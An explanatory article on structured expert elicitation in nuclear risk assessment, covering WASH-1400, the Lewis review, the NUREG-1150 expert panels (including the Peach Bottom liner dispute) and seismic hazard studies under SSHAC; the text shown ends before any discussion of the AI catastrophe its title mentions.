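# Structured expert elicitation for rare-event probabilities: nuclear risk assessment and its use for AI catastrophe

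## Why reactor risk studies need experts' probabilities

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities and recording their reasons. Nuclear risk analysts adapted it from decision analysis, which had developed mostly around business choices, because they needed probabilities for accidents that had happened rarely or never. People who study catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem because there are no past cases to count, and some have begun to use the nuclear methods.

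In the first decades of nuclear power, engineers designed each plant to withstand the accidents they thought credible, such as a loss of outside electricity, without estimating accident probabilities. Early attempts to estimate them went badly, as Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400* (2016), a short history published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1957, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued a study of worst-case reactor accidents. Some of the experts consulted for it refused to give a probability, because any figure would suggest that the probability could be known. In the 1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the low end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The commission decided not to publish the estimate.

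The operating record was also too short to show how often reactor cores melt. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) put commercial experience with the largest reactors at about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with no core melt. By the usual statistical rule, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, at which a country with a hundred reactors would average one melt a year.

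### Breaking an accident into steps

Analysts partly avoid this difficulty by using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break an accident into sequences of events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities into a risk estimate. The first full PRA of nuclear plants was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT carried out for the government.

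The team's main tool was the event tree. NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains it using a break in a reactor's coolant piping. The analyst starts with the break, called the initiating event, and traces what could happen next. The path splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure.

Here is a small tree with invented numbers. A coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The main emergency cooling system fails to respond 1 time in 100. When it fails, a backup system also fails 1 time in 10.

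| Path after the break | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main system works | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | 990 in a million | Core stays cool |
| Main system fails, backup works | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | 9 in a million | Core stays cool |
| Both systems fail | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in a million | Core damage |

The backup's 1 in 10 chance of failure applies only when the main system has already failed. Whatever stopped the main system, such as a power cut or botched maintenance, may stop the backup too, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooked this and gave the backup the same 1 in 100 chance as the main system would calculate an overall probability of 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low.

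A real PRA has many initiating events and far larger trees. To estimate the probability on a single branch, the analyst often needs a fault tree, which works backward from a system's failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year.

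Some of these branches have good data. Plant staff repeatedly test standby pumps and diesel generators, so records of failures to start accumulate. NRC analysts later took most of their industry-average figures from operations between 1998 and 2002, though for many initiating events they needed older data to find enough cases. Other branches have almost no data. Lewis and colleagues gave the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel as a case with no experience at all. In the invented tree, the backup's 1 in 10 is the poorly supported number, because only occasions when the main system had really failed would count as evidence for it. After core damage, analysts also need to know how high the pressure inside the containment building will rise and at what pressure the building will fail, and no operating record covers that.

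This is where analysts turn to experts. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, reserve the method for quantities that nobody can measure in practice but on which related theory and measurements bear, such as the spread of a toxic plume 50 km from its source when researchers can measure it only at 1 km. They rule out the speed of light, which physicists have measured to everyone's satisfaction, and the existence of God, on which nobody is an expert in the relevant sense. On this view, an expert adds no new data. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) agree in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, written as NRC guidance for a nuclear waste site. They describe judgment as a way to draw conflicting information together, and say analysts should resort to it only when they cannot practically get the answer by other means.

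### What an expert's probability means

An expert's probability is subjective, meaning that it is the expert's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, given what the expert knows. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, contrast it with two older interpretations of probability. One counts equally likely outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. The other uses the long-run frequency in repeated trials, so a thumbtack that lands point up 420 times in 1,000 has a probability of about 0.42 of landing that way. Neither helps much with an accident at a particular plant next year, because the outcomes are not equally likely and next year will happen only once, with ageing equipment and some new staff.

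Analysts can measure an expert's degree of belief by offering a choice between two bets. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who chooses between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 white balls. A forecaster who prefers the urn thinks rain is less than 50% likely. The analyst changes the share of red balls until the forecaster no longer cares which bet to take, and that share is the forecaster's probability of rain.

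Lewis and colleagues answered the objection that experts' probabilities are only opinions by pointing to horse racing, where the final odds are the opinions of handicappers and bettors and match the results remarkably well over many races. The comparison is too favorable to reactor experts, because handicappers see the result of every race they judge, while someone who estimates the probability of a core melt may never see one. Goossens and Cooke add that no rational mechanism exists for persuading two people to adopt the same degree of belief, so disagreement among experts is normal and is weak evidence that any of them is careless.

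PRA separates two kinds of uncertainty an expert can have. Suppose everyone knew that a certain pipe breaks on average exactly once in 10,000 reactor-years. They still couldn't say whether it will break this year. This uncertainty from chance variation is called aleatory. In practice nobody knows the exact rate either, and this uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. More research can reduce it. In NRC guidance on PRA, the model's random events represent the aleatory uncertainty, while the epistemic uncertainty concerns how analysts have formulated the model.

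An expert who gives a single frequency leaves out how uncertain they are, so the analyst wants a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. An expert might think it 5% likely that the pipe breaks less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, 50% likely that it breaks less than once in 10,000, and 95% likely that it breaks less than once in 1,000. The range from the 5% point to the 95% point is the expert's 90% interval. Analysts often fit a log-normal curve to such points, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Its median here is 1 in 10,000, but its mean is about 2.7 in 10,000, because the high values pull the mean up. The mean gives the chance of a break next year. Lewis and colleagues reported that some readers of WASH-1400 mistook its medians for means and concluded that the study predicted lower failure rates than it did.

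Whether such distributions deserve trust depends largely on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 90% of a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals contain the true value, but experts commonly draw their intervals too narrow. No one can check a figure of 1 in a million per year by waiting, so some analysts test their experts on other questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will learn.

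### Asking a question that has an answer

Two experts can also disagree because they understood the question differently. "How likely is a large pipe break?" does not specify which pipes, how large a hole, what kind of plant or what period. Winkler and colleagues recommend the clairvoyance test, which the decision analysts Spetzler and Staël von Holstein proposed in 1975. Under this test, a question is complete if someone who could see the future perfectly, but could not guess what the analyst had in mind, could answer it without asking for more information.

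A related rule is to ask only about quantities that someone could observe, at least in principle. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a computer model that simulates water moving through rock and uses a single number for the spacing of fractures. Real fractures come in all sizes and run in all directions, so the number corresponds to nothing in the ground, and an expert's estimate of it can't be right or wrong. The analyst should ask about something physical, such as the permeability of the fractures, and derive the model's number from the answer. An accident frequency also looks like a model's number, but the analyst can meet the rule by asking for a count instead, such as how many such breaks would occur in 100,000 reactor-years at plants of this design.

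People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it, so Winkler and colleagues suggest asking about the extremes before the middle.

### Combining experts who disagree

When several experts give estimates, the analyst usually needs one figure for the branch, and the method of averaging can matter more than any individual expert's estimate. For example, three experts might put the chance of some failure at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by three, is about 3.4 in 10,000. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 1 in 100,000, which is lower by a factor of about 34.

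The arithmetic mean is essentially a third of the highest estimate, because the other two are too small to affect it much. The geometric mean averages the powers of ten, so a very low estimate affects it as much as a very high one. If the most optimistic expert moved from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean would drop to about 1 in 460,000.

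There is a good argument for the arithmetic mean. If one of the three experts is right and the analyst has no idea which, each has a one-third chance of being right, and the rules of probability then give the arithmetic mean. The argument for the geometric mean is more practical, because it is that one alarmist or one writing error should not determine the result. Which argument is stronger depends on why the high estimate is high, and an analyst can learn this only if the experts have given their reasons.

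### Judgment in the Reactor Safety Study

The WASH-1400 team used judgment throughout, but informally. NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), another appendix to the study, describes how the team arrived at failure rates for pumps, valves, pipes and other parts. The nuclear record was thin. Of about 700 failures and anomalies reported in 1972, 303, from 17 plants, were relevant. The team added military, NASA and industrial figures, plotted the data, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points, rounding its ends to the nearest half power of ten. The range for an emergency diesel generator failing to start was between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. People with experience of reliability work and plant operation decided how much weight to give each point.

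The team improvised where it had no figures to plot, and one improvisation became notorious. It needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the chain reaction, would all fail in a boiling water reactor. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing was that number cubed, or 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures caused the other two rods to fail, the chance was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two estimates and got 1 in a billion.

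Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The independent-failure figure was absurdly low, and nothing justified assuming that the two models were equally far from the truth in opposite directions. A plain average of the same two numbers gives roughly 1 in a million. The panel also cited evidence that the NRC's staff had used since. A test at a U.S.-designed reactor in Germany had found the whole emergency shutdown system inoperable. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, the staff estimated a rate of about 1.5 failures per 1,000 reactor-years. The panel then assumed monthly tests, so a failed system would be out of action for about two weeks, and estimated a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would fail when needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

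The panel still called subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate, as long as analysts labelled them and stated their limits. The team had used them only for individual steps, as the panel noted, and had not asked anyone to guess the probability of a core melt as a whole. But the panel complained that readers often could not tell which numbers were judgments, which were measurements and which came from a model, and so could not check them. The team had also studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred without estimating the extra uncertainty.

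The panel could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds, a factor of 5 either way, were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study, set the panel's findings beside earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It judged the average risk in WASH-1400 most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

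Completeness was a harder problem, because an analyst can never prove that a tree contains every important path. Panel members disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

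In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as more important than most engineers believed. The accident supports the study's trees, but it is much weaker evidence about the probabilities, since a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, judged some forty years after the study that its frequencies were "more or less right" and that the errors lay where data and experiments had been lacking.

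The team had filled those gaps with judgment. In the 1980s the NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in a study called NUREG-1150, and its analysts built a formal procedure for questioning experts. They did so partly in response to the Lewis panel's criticisms, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*.

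## The expert panels of NUREG-1150

NUREG-1150 covers one reactor at each of five plants of different designs: Surry in Virginia, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. Surry and Peach Bottom were the two plants the WASH-1400 team had studied in detail, so readers can compare the old estimates with the new ones. The analysts described the plants as they stood in about March 1988. They gave a range with each main result because poor treatment of uncertainty had been one of the chief complaints about WASH-1400.

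The NRC revised its methods after receiving comments on a draft of the study. The draft, issued in February 1987, drew 55 sets of comments, about 800 pages in all, and further comments from three review committees, according to the final summary report, *Severe Accident Risks* (NRC, 1990). One committee, led by the physicist Herbert Kouts, reviewed how the draft's analysts had estimated uncertainty. Its comments also shaped the new procedure for questioning experts, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* (Wheeler and colleagues, 1989) lists improvements on the draft in nearly every step of the procedure: the choice of experts, their training, the choice and presentation of questions, the questioning itself and the combining of answers.

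Hora and Iman (1989) set out the principles behind the new version in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*. The analysts should choose experts who are likely to disagree, train them against known biases, document everything, and preserve the uncertainty in the experts' answers.

The NRC issued a second draft in June 1989. A new committee under Kouts reviewed it for about a year, and the American Nuclear Society reviewed it separately. Both committees were broadly positive and urged the NRC to publish without major reanalysis, which it did in December 1990. The society's committee considered the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed and told readers to stop using the first draft's results.

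### How the panels worked

The procedure was time-consuming and expensive, according to Wheeler and colleagues, so the analysts used it for only a small share of the uncertain numbers. They sent a question to a panel only if the uncertainty was large, the answer probably mattered to the risk, and no widely accepted data existed. They drew up a first list using the results of the 1987 draft, and the experts could add or drop questions. The final list had 28 questions, which the analysts called issues. Project staff and specialists at the national laboratories supplied the distributions for less important numbers.

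| Panel | Example of an issue | Issues | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident frequency, and pump seals (two panels) | How often do the seals on the coolant pumps fail, and how badly do they leak? | 6 | 11 |
| Events inside the reactor vessel | How much hydrogen does a melting core produce? | 4 | 9 |
| Loads on the containment | How far does the pressure rise when the vessel breaks? | 3 | 8 |
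| Molten core and containment | Does molten debris break through the steel shell at Peach Bottom? | 2 | 6 |
| Strength of the containment | At what pressure does the building fail, and where? | 5 | 10 |
| Release of radioactive material | How much escapes from the vessel? | 8 | 9 |

The seven panels had between 3 and 10 members each, for a total of 52 people, one of whom sat on two panels. The NRC looked for recognized expertise, shown for example by publications, and mixed industry, government and universities so that each panel would consider a problem from several viewpoints. But by the affiliations in the final report, only 5 of the 52 worked at universities, while 10 worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which carried out much of the analysis. Another panelist, Joseph Murphy, was one of the project's three managers. Probably few people understood these accidents, but experts from one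 small community can share mistaken assumptions, which averaging their answers does not remove.

Specialists in decision analysis trained both the experts and the staff who would question them. The experts learned how people misjudge probabilities, especially through overconfidence, and practiced on almanac questions (general-knowledge questions with known answers). An expert might give 90% intervals for the lengths of ten rivers, then see how many intervals missed the true length. The analysts used these questions only for practice and did not score the experts on questions about reactors, so the study did not test the experts' calibration in their own field.

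At a first meeting, the staff presented the issues and the evidence, and outside researchers, plant representatives and other interested parties gave their views. The presentations often took several days. Each expert also received a written statement that defined the issue, listed the relevant research and plant data, and specified which accident conditions to assume.

The statement also suggested how to decompose the issue into smaller questions with a tree diagram. For example, to estimate the chance that radioactive material bypasses the containment, an expert could separately consider openings that existed before the accident, openings that the accident caused, and ruptured tubes in the steam generators. The first group could be divided again by cause, into ageing parts and mistakes in testing or maintenance. The NRC's analysts relied on psychological research in which people judged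 complex quantities more accurately after breaking them down.

The experts then had one to four months to prepare. They could choose a different decomposition, look for more evidence or run their own calculations. Several panels met again during this time, and the staff briefed some of them on other panels' conclusions. An expert on containment pressure, for example, needs to know how much hydrogen is available to burn.

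At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another, and the discussion often led them to change their preliminary judgments. They did not discuss the probabilities themselves, because the analysts feared that experts who heard one another's numbers would move toward the group's view without noticing.

The experts gave their probabilities in private, usually to two staff members, one trained in elicitation and one familiar with the technical subject. The staff recorded the experts' reasons along with the numbers, assembled each expert's distribution from its parts, and sent the write-up back to the expert to check. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) contains the record for the panel on events inside the vessel. For each issue, it gives the definition, each expert's reasoning and distribution under a letter instead of a name, how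 the staff combined the distributions, and the result. A reader can therefore trace a number in the risk model to the argument for it, which the Lewis panel had often found impossible in WASH-1400.

The staff combined the experts' distributions by averaging them with equal weights. They cited studies in which this method had performed best, but other researchers dispute that claim.

### Molten debris at Peach Bottom

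One panel split about evenly over how likely molten core debris would be to breach the steel containment at Peach Bottom after leaving the reactor vessel. The vessel stands on a hollow concrete pedestal inside a steel shell, the drywell, which forms part of the containment. If the core melts through the bottom of the vessel, the debris falls onto the floor inside the pedestal. It can then flow out through an open doorway and across the drywell floor to the shell. There it may melt the steel, or weaken it with heat until the pressure inside tears it. NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the final report, describes what the experts did.

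The analysts began by defining five conditions that might affect the answer:

- how fast the debris flows out of the vessel (high, medium or low);
- the pressure in the vessel (high or low);
- how much of the metal in the debris has not yet oxidized (high or low);
- how far the debris is above its melting point (more or less than 100 K);
- whether water covers the drywell floor.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 cases. Six experts considered the issue: David Bradley of Sandia, Michael Corradini of the University of Wisconsin, George Greene of Brookhaven National Laboratory, Michael Hazzan of the engineering firm Stone & Webster, Mujid Kazimi of MIT and Raj Sehgal of the electricity industry's research institute. For each case, each expert gave the probability that the shell would have failed by a given time after the vessel broke.

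The experts generally agreed that the steel shell would fail once it reached somewhere between 1,100 and 1,300 K, that the composition and temperature of the debris were important, and that if the shell failed, it would most likely do so within the first hour. But they disagreed sharply about whether the debris would heat the shell to that temperature, and most of their individual probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

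In one case, debris with a lot of unoxidized metal flows slowly from a vessel at low pressure, less than 100 K above its melting point, onto a dry floor. Three experts put the probability of failure at about 1 and three put it at about 0, so the average was 0.5. When the floor was wet, one of the three who had expected failure switched from 1 to 0 because he thought the water would stop the debris before it reached the wall. The other two thought water would make little difference, and the average fell to 0.33.

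In a case with a high flow of very hot debris on a dry floor, the average was 0.87. With cooler debris it was 0.68, and this was one of the few cases in which some experts gave intermediate probabilities. The averages for all 48 cases ranged from 0.33 to 0.87.

Much of the disagreement seems to have come from different views of what would limit the debris's spread. Some experts thought it would spread like a thick liquid, limited by its resistance to flow. Others thought heat loss would limit it. Each expert was consistent from case to case, and most were very confident, even though their theories were incompatible.

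The NRC rightly warns that the average can be misleading here. In the dry-floor case, three experts gave a probability of 0 and three gave 1, so nobody believed the average of 0.5. That figure makes sense only as even odds between two theories, and the odds are even because of who was on the panel. If the NRC had replaced one of the experts who said 0 with another who said 1, the average would have been 0.67, with no change in the physical evidence. The panel was probably a fair sample of opinion in 1989, but the split among six experts is weak evidence of how molten metal flows.

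The averages had a large effect on the results. In the Peach Bottom analysis, the mean probability that the containment fails early, given core damage, was 0.56. It dropped to 0.20 when the analysts assumed that debris could not break through the shell. Accidents in which the shell fails this way account for about 70% of the mean estimate for later cancer deaths and about 60% for early deaths. The published risk is therefore much higher than the optimists on the panel would have estimated, and lower than the pessimists would have.

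### What became of the disagreement

Researchers who continued to work on the shell, also called the liner, used experts differently. *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure* (1991) proposes that researchers build one detailed analysis from all the relevant earlier work, invite comments from most of the people whose work they used, and publish those comments with their own replies. Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila (1993) apply this method in *The probability of liner failure in a Mark-I containment, Part 1*. They model the physical events in order, up to the moment debris touches the steel, link the steps with probabilities, and allow for different scenarios where the physics is in doubt. Under this method, an expert who disagrees has to say which step is wrong, whereas under the NUREG-1150 procedure an expert's 0 or 1 entered the average whether or not anyone had answered the argument for it.

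In the follow-up, *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner* (1993), four organizations, including Sandia and Argonne National Laboratory, independently evaluated parts of the problem. According to the report, their results had converged enough to consider the issue resolved. Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence than an observed accident, but much better than the three-against-three split a few years earlier.

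Later risk studies still included the shell after the resolution. In an uncertainty analysis for Peach Bottom, NRC ranked the area of the hole in the liner among the most important inputs for one of the results, though not for individual cancer risk. When NRC staff considered improvements to containments, they also examined an alternate water supply for the drywell sprays, which is relevant to the condition that had changed one panelist's mind.

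Work on the pressure rise at vessel breach followed a similar course. The main worry was direct containment heating, in which a spray of molten debris heats the air in the containment building. Pilch, Allen and Klamerus (1996), in *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants*, treat the issue as resolved if the conditional probability of containment failure is below 0.1.

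### From distributions to risk estimates

The panels supplied distributions, but an event tree needs a single number on each branch. The analysts therefore ran the whole calculation many times, each time with a different set of values drawn from the distributions. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation draws every value at random. It needs many runs because random draws can cluster and leave parts of a distribution almost unsampled. Computer capacity was limited, so the analysts used Latin hypercube sampling, a variant that needs fewer runs.

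Suppose the analyst has time for 100 runs. The analyst divides the distribution of each input into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. Exactly five of the pipe-break values then come from the lowest 5% of the distribution, and exactly five from the highest 5%. The analyst shuffles the values for each input and assigns them to the runs, so the first run might combine a high pipe-break frequency with a low failure rate for pumps. If two inputs tend to be high together, the analyst can arrange the pairing to reflect that. Each run produces one core damage frequency and one estimate of each kind of harm. When the analyst sorts the 100 results, the fifth lowest is roughly the 5th percentile and the middle of the list is the median.

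The analysts made a special case of the Peach Bottom shell by treating its failure as an epistemic question, meaning that under given conditions the debris either breaches the shell or does not, and nobody knows which. If the panel's average probability of failure was 0.3, they set the branch probability to 1 in 30% of the runs and to 0 in the other 70%. The mean risk is about the same as if they had used 0.3 in every run, but the range is wider, because in some runs the shell always fails under those conditions and in others it never does. The final range therefore reflects the panel's disagreement, which the average conceals.

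The NRC describes the resulting distributions as subjective because many of their inputs are subjective. The ranges include variation in the weather but no other uncertainty about how radioactive material spreads outside the plant and harms people, because the analysts had no time to include it. Sampling error alone could change an estimated mean by a factor of about two.

### The core damage frequencies

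For the two plants that WASH-1400 also covered, NRC gives these estimates, converted here to accidents per million reactor-years. Internal causes are mainly equipment failures and operator errors, and include the loss of outside electricity.

| Plant and cause | 5% point | Median | Mean | 95% point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surry, internal causes | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Surry, fire | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |
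| Peach Bottom, internal causes | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Peach Bottom, fire | 1.1 | 12 | 20 | 64 |

The analysts also estimated core damage from earthquakes, but the answer depended heavily on which of two rival studies of earthquake frequency they used.

The corresponding WASH-1400 estimates for internal causes were 46 per million at Surry and 26 per million at Peach Bottom. The NUREG-1150 median is half the WASH-1400 estimate at Surry and about one-fourteenth at Peach Bottom.

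At both plants the largest internal contributor was a station blackout, the loss of both outside electricity and the plant's own alternating-current supply. It accounted for about 27 of Surry's 40 per million. A blackout can damage the core by stopping the cooling of the seals on the coolant pumps, which may then leak until the core is uncovered. One panel was devoted to those seals, so expert judgment affected the core damage frequency too. Still, only 6 of the 28 issues concerned the frequency of accidents, while the other 22 concerned what happens once the core starts to melt, where data are scarcest.

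The ranges are narrower than one might expect, given that the Lewis panel had been sure that bounds of a factor of 5 either way were too narrow for WASH-1400. For internal causes, the new 5% and 95% points are 3.4 times below and 5.7 times above the median at Surry, and 5.4 times below and 6.8 times above it at Peach Bottom. These ranges may be reasonable, since by 1988 the analysts had more operating data and better models of common-cause failures, or they may reflect the overconfidence that the training was meant to reduce. The study did not test the experts' calibration, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

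The estimates were still useful because they drew attention to particular weaknesses. NRC staff reported that after the study identified certain important possible accidents at the Zion plant, its owner committed to changes to make them less frequent.

The second Kouts committee was more worried about very low numbers, and the NRC printed its cautions beside the tables and graphs. One covers core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which include Peach Bottom's mean for internal causes. The other covers estimated risks at or below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, which readers should view "with caution because of the potential impact of events not studied".

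A PRA reaches such numbers within a few steps. At Peach Bottom, multiplying a core damage frequency of 4.5 in a million by a 0.56 chance of early containment failure gives 2.5 in a million, before the analyst has considered the size of the release, the wind or the evacuation. The mean estimate of early deaths from fires at Surry is about 3 in 100 million per reactor-year, well inside the range the committee warned about.

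Missing events are the main reason for doubt at this level. NRC lists several things its analysts could not properly quantify or left out, including sabotage, mistaken actions by operators that make an accident worse, design and construction errors, and differences between plants in how seriously management takes safety. Suppose an analyst calculates that a large release will happen once in 10 million reactor-years, but has overlooked a cause that produces one every million reactor-years. The true frequency is then 11 times the estimate. Better experts on the existing panels would not have corrected this error, because nobody had asked them about the missing cause.

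## Seismic hazard and the SSHAC procedure

The NUREG-1150 analysts used two rival earthquake studies, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the NRC and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. Both appeared in 1989 and covered nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, with 56 sites in common. The U.S. Geological Survey had prompted the studies when it reconsidered the 1886 earthquake in Charleston, South Carolina, and advised the NRC that a similar one could happen there again or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard.

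A seismic hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Analysts need a source model, which describes where earthquakes start, how often and how large, and a ground-motion model, which describes how strongly the site shakes in an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance. Two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site quite differently, so a ground-motion model gives a distribution and not a single value. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the standard calculation, which in simplified form is:

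λ(a) = ν₁P₁(a) + ν₂P₂(a) + …

Here ν₁ is the yearly number of earthquakes in the first source above some minimum magnitude, and P₁(a) is the fraction of them that shake the site harder than level a. The sum over all sources, λ(a), is the yearly rate at which the shaking exceeds a. Analysts repeat the calculation for many levels and plot the results as a hazard curve, which falls as the shaking gets stronger.

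Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists do not understand their causes well. Both models therefore depend heavily on judgment.

### Two answers for the same sites

According to a National Research Council review, Livermore and EPRI ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but their mean estimates of the hazard differed by orders of magnitude. Livermore's means were consistently higher. The gap included shaking with yearly rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which usually contributes most to reactor risk. The medians were closer together, because Livermore's wider distributions raised its means more than its medians. So the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tell which plants faced the most earthquake hazard, but not how serious earthquakes were compared with other causes of accidents.

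The two teams had questioned their experts differently, as the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes. Livermore sent written questionnaires to individuals on two panels, one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion. It held no workshops, gave the experts only the data they asked for, and did not encourage them to compare their assessments. EPRI gave everyone the same database, held workshops, and grouped its source experts into teams that each included a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist. For ground motion, EPRI's own analysts, not a panel, chose three models and weighted them.

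An early comparison by Livermore in 1987 found that the teams had used different minimum magnitudes and ground-motion models, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council observed that these choices explained why the answers differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

Later work traced much of the gap to the questioning. One problem concerned two numbers, a and b, that seismologists use to describe how often earthquakes of each size occur. The yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more is 10 to the power (a − bM). A high a means more earthquakes overall, and a high b means that large ones are rarer compared with small ones. Suppose the record in some area shows one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. Several pairs of values fit that record, but only if a high a goes with a high b, as these invented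 numbers show:

| a | b | Magnitude 4 or more | Magnitude 7 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | once in 10 years | once in 40,000 years |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | once in 10 years | once in 2,500 years |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | 4 a year | once in 63 years |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | once in 400 years | once in 1.6 million years |

An expert who is unsure between the first two rows might report only that a is 2.2 or 3.8 and that b is 0.8 or 1.2. If the analyst then treats a and b as independent, the calculation includes the last two rows, which contradict the record. This makes the mean rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes about 19 times higher, almost entirely because of the third row, even though the expert has made no mistake about earthquakes. Showing the expert the implied rates would reveal the error immediately, but Livermore gave its experts only limited feedback.

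The other problem was that one member of Livermore's five-person ground-motion panel gave estimates far outside the range of the other four. Suppose four experts' models imply that strong shaking occurs once in 100,000 years and the fifth's implies once in 1,000 years. The equal-weight mean is 21 in 100,000 per year, which is 21 times the other four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. The median is still 1 in 100,000 per year. Moderate disagreement about the strength of shaking can produce a difference this large because the hazard curve is steep.

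Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s and combined their ground-motion estimates differently. The National Research Council reported that after corrections to the elicitation, the gap in the mean estimates shrank to small factors, which it considered satisfactory agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was less positive in its later history, reporting that differences remained after Livermore revised its ground-motion estimates. The two accounts are compatible if the remaining differences were modest, and both suggest that the way the experts were questioned strongly affected the original results.

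### The committee's diagnosis

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). It had seven members, and its chairman was Robert Budnitz, formerly of the Lewis panel. Some sponsors wanted it to settle which study was right. The committee decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method, and did not look for specific errors in either study.

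Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the differences between such studies came from procedure rather than from earth science. This is too strong as a general claim, since the two teams' ground-motion models and soil corrections were technical choices. It is also partly circular, because the committee had not made the detailed comparison that could have shown how much of the gap came from each cause. But the case of a and b shows that a purely procedural mistake can be very large.

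The committee found several recurring faults in earlier studies. Experts, analysts and sponsors shared responsibility so loosely that nobody was accountable for the result. Experts had too little time to question one another, and some felt no connection to the final numbers. Analysts also committed to weighting the experts equally before they knew whether equal weights would suit the panel.

Budnitz and colleagues' most important change was to seek a distribution that represented "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations in the whole informed technical community. Previous studies had tried to combine the opinions of a particular panel. The center is roughly the most credible value, the body is the bulk of the distribution, and the range includes the less likely interpretations that the evidence still supports. The views of the "informed" community are those that other specialists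 would hold if they had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions.

The committee wanted an assessment of how well the evidence supports each interpretation. A poll would instead measure what specialists currently think, including those who have not read the latest data or who favor their own model. The current NRC guidance makes this aim clearer by referring to technically defensible interpretations rather than the community's views.

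The difference matters most for outliers. Suppose the outlier on the five-person panel agrees that only 1 in 100 specialists would share the view. An analyst representing the panel must still give the view a weight of 1/5, but one representing the field should give it a weight nearer 1/100, which cuts the mean in the example above from 21 to about 2 in 100,000. The committee applied this argument only to experts who could not support an unusual view with data or reasoning. This restriction matters because a lone expert is sometimes right, and the number of people who hold a view is poor evidence of whether it is true.

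The committee also wanted experts to stop acting as advocates. Under the new procedure, each panelist in the Peach Bottom dispute over the steel shell would have had to assess and weight both theories of how molten debris spreads. The panel's average estimate might still have been 0.5, but individual members would then have held that estimate themselves.

### Who does what

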